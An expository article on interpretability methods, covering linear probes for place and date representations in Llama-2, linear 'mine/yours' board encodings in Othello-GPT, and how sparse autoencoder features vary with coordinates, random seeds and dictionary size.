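The restatement in the table replaces the angle with an effect, which is often what researchers care about. It appears in a proof in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), which shows that wᵀ(z − z′) = 0 if w is the readout for one concept and z and z′ represent two inputs that differ only in another concept. This equation holds in every copy. Another step in the proof expresses the change that a concept causes as a multiple of that concept's own readout. That step uses a readout as a direction, so it would not survive a shear.

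### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on Llama-2 models to predict the locations of places and the dates of people, artworks and news headlines. They concluded that the models have linear representations of space and time, not just a large collection of superficial statistics. The probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world and 0.79 to 0.84 for the death years of historical figures.

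Any invertible matrix preserves this decodability but can change distances in latent space. Suppose the first latent coordinate is a city's longitude and the second is something unrelated, with Lisbon at (−9, 1), Madrid at (−4, 2) and Athens at (24, 1). Madrid is about 5 units from Lisbon, and Athens is 33. If we multiply the second coordinate by 100 and adjust the readout to match, Madrid is about 100 units from Lisbon and Athens is still 33. Athens is now Lisbon's nearest neighbour, although a probe can still recover every longitude exactly. The distances between the probe's predicted locations stay the same, so a researcher comparing a model with a map should use those.

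The way a probe is trained can make its results depend on the choice of coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which penalises large probe weights by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the error. Suppose one latent coordinate determines the answer exactly, its squared values add up to 100 over the training data, and λ is 1. Ridge regression then multiplies the correct predictions by 100/101, giving an R² of 0.9999. In a copy of the model that stores this coordinate at a tenth of its size, the squares add up to 1, the predictions shrink by half and R² falls to 0.75. Choosing λ separately for each copy corrects for a change in overall scale, but not fully for uneven stretching.

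Later studies tested how much of the probes' success has a simpler explanation. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, which record the words that each word tends to occur near. These vectors are fixed, so no network processes the name of the place or person. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people with the same name. The table compares them on the same test items.

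| Representation | R² for latitude, longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Llama-2 clearly does best on places, but most of its advantage comes from getting the country right. Guessing the average location of the places in each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, probes on every representation predicted that continent's places worse than a constant guess at their average position would have. So the coordinates of places can be decoded from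 every copy of Llama-2, but the evidence that the model has something like a map is much weaker.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different baseline, predicting locations from short sequences of letters in place names and treating the result as a floor. The floor was an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes covered 63% to 77% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. For New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, so they provide no evidence of a map of the city.

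The two studies are compatible, because the spelling of a place's name contains less information about the place than the words that people use around the name. With the Wikipedia vectors as the baseline, Llama-2-7B would close about half of the gap between that baseline and 1 ((0.89 − 0.79)/(1 − 0.79) = 0.48). Garg's result shows that the model encodes more information about places than their names contain, and Barenholtz's shows that much of this information could consist of associations between words.

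### Black and white, mine and yours

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without telling it that there was a board. The paper then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for a model with random weights, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Linear probes did poorly, so the model seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

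In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state for each square and move number gave 61.8%.

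A linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, although together these determine the colour. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black if mt = 1 and white if mt = −1. Suppose a linear score am + bt + c were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases are (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their scores add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. The scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative as well, which is impossible.

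A linear probe on Othello-GPT accurately recovers the owner of a disc, but not its colour. Nanda and colleagues got the accurate result by changing the property they were looking for, not the latent coordinates. Applying an invertible matrix to the coordinates could not have had this effect, because it never changes what is linearly decodable. Both results therefore hold for every equivalent copy of Othello-GPT. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly is ambiguous until someone specifies which description of the board is meant.

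Comparison with Garg's baseline also supports the second description. The baseline uses who placed each disc but ignores flips, and it correctly classifies 80% of squares as black, white or empty. The linear probe for colour reached only 74%. For ownership, the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, so the model must keep track of flips.

To test whether the model uses this information, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's weights for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, so that the model would treat a disc as the other player's. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Using a readout as a direction is safe in the residual stream because readouts and directions change in the same way under rotations and reflections.

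*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained versions of Othello-GPT with fewer layers. A linear probe could recover the board from a one-layer model. Interventions showed that this model did not use the information to choose moves, but that a four-layer model did.

### How a sparse autoencoder chooses features

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has already named. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, look for features without labels. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the representations h of a larger one. Its encoder computes a long list of activations, most of them zero, and its decoder uses them to reconstruct h:

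a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each column of W_dec is a direction in latent space, and the columns form a dictionary, usually with many more directions than the space has dimensions. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each dictionary direction instead corresponds to one understandable feature.

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …). The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, encourages few and small activations. TopK SAEs omit this penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

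Both terms in a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) loss depend on lengths. Suppose an SAE may use only one of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) to reconstruct the vector (3, 2). The first gives (3, 0), with a squared error of 4, and the second gives (0, 2), with a squared error of 9, so the SAE should use the first. In a copy of the network that doubles the second coordinate, the vector is (3, 4) and the squared errors are 16 and 9, so the SAE should use the second. A researcher would therefore report different active features for two networks that behave identically.

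The L1 penalty needs a standard of length. Without one, halving every activation and doubling every direction would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the usual remedy is to give every direction a length of one. But a shear or an uneven stretch changes which vectors have length one.

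An existing dictionary can be carried over to another copy. If h becomes Dh, the decoder DW_dec with the encoder W_enc D⁻¹ gives the same activations as before (b_dec also becomes Db_dec). The claim that this dictionary is the best one does not carry over unless D is a rotation or reflection, because an SAE trained on the new representations would otherwise minimise a different loss. Rotations and reflections are the only permitted changes of basis in the residual stream, so the objection is stronger for SAEs trained inside attention heads. Even in the residual stream, though, the loss weights errors in directions that later layers ignore as heavily as errors in directions they use.

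In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), Saraswatula and Klindt changed the coordinates by whitening the representations before training SAEs. On a standard set of benchmarks, one measure of how well a few SAE features predict a property improved by 7.3%, and a measure of how well SAEs help remove spurious correlations improved by 54%. The choice of coordinates therefore affects what an SAE learns in practice as well as in theory.

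### Different seeds, different features

SAEs can also learn different features when the network and its coordinates stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Reordering an SAE's features doesn't change what it computes, so they first found the one-to-one matching between the two SAEs' features with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

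Dictionaries of about 33,000 features for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The shared fraction fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training.

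Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how stable individual features were across 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that at least 95% of the other SAEs had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5% of the other SAEs.

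| SAE type (average or fixed number of active features) | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty (62) | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK (32) | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK (64) | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature (58) | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |

The L1 penalty produced the most stable features but the least accurate reconstructions. In the main TopK setting, longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%.

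Deleting the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned parts of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

### The same subspace with different axes

Unstable features can still describe a stable subspace. Suppose a model uses a plane in its latent space to represent several related properties. One SAE may describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with the same directions rotated by 45 degrees. The cosine of each direction with its closest match in the other dictionary is then about 0.707, barely enough to count as shared, even though both dictionaries span the same plane. The match can be worse in a shared subspace with more dimensions. For example, with four perpendicular directions in each dictionary,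 the best cosine can be as low as 0.5.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every SAE, and their learned directions closely matched the true ones. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different SAEs found similar subspaces for them.

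GPT-2 shows a similar pattern. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as for its own. This is limited evidence, because the unstable features effectively filled about 60% of the space's dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size contains 60% of a vector's squared length on average. Better evidence comes from a linear classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions. It worked nearly as well on other SAEs, so unstable features tend to occur in the same part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature arises from a free choice of axes.

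*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such choices. Many concepts seem to lie along curves or surfaces in latent space. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in GPT-2. An SAE can describe a circle with a few directions that span its plane, or with many features that each cover a short arc. In either case, a claim about one direction describes only part of the circle, and researchers have to study groups of features to find the whole.

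There can therefore be good evidence that a plane carries the day of the week without good evidence that a particular direction in it encodes Monday. The same distinction appears in the earlier table for changes of basis, but the cause is different here. The SAEs give different results for the same fixed network because their training has several good solutions, and the starting weights determine which one it reaches.

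### How large should a dictionary be?

A dictionary's size also affects which features it contains. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. They inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked some of the information they captured. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in a dictionary half its size.

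Larger dictionaries are more complete but not necessarily more fundamental. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". One with nine can include a feature for each combination and activate only "blue square". If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), the L1 penalty for representing (1, 1) is 2 with separate features, but only √2, about 1.41, with a combined feature of length one. The penalty favours the combined feature even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

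To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary for GPT-2, describing each direction with about four of 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany and a few others. The breakdowns are approximate, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. But a language model given a breakdown could pick out the matching feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. These results don't establish either the Einstein feature or its parts as the basic units.

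### Does a dictionary have to be unique?

These results count against the idea that an SAE recovers a single true list of a model's features, but they don't show that SAEs are useless. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the latent space, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

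This is a good defence when a researcher can check the result directly. Someone who uses an SAE feature to find mislabelled training examples can look at the examples, and it doesn't matter whether another SAE would have found them with two features instead of one. The defence is weaker for a more ambitious use that Paulo and Belrose describe, listing all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it will never lie. That requires a complete list, and each of their SAEs missed understandable features that others found.

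Even a pragmatic user needs evidence that a feature reflects the model. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score well, but few of the features reappeared in SAEs trained with other seeds. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a problem that was not apparent from the descriptions. They also used this comparison to build new dictionaries, collecting features from many SAEs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training briefly from that starting point. The new dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed the representations about as well.
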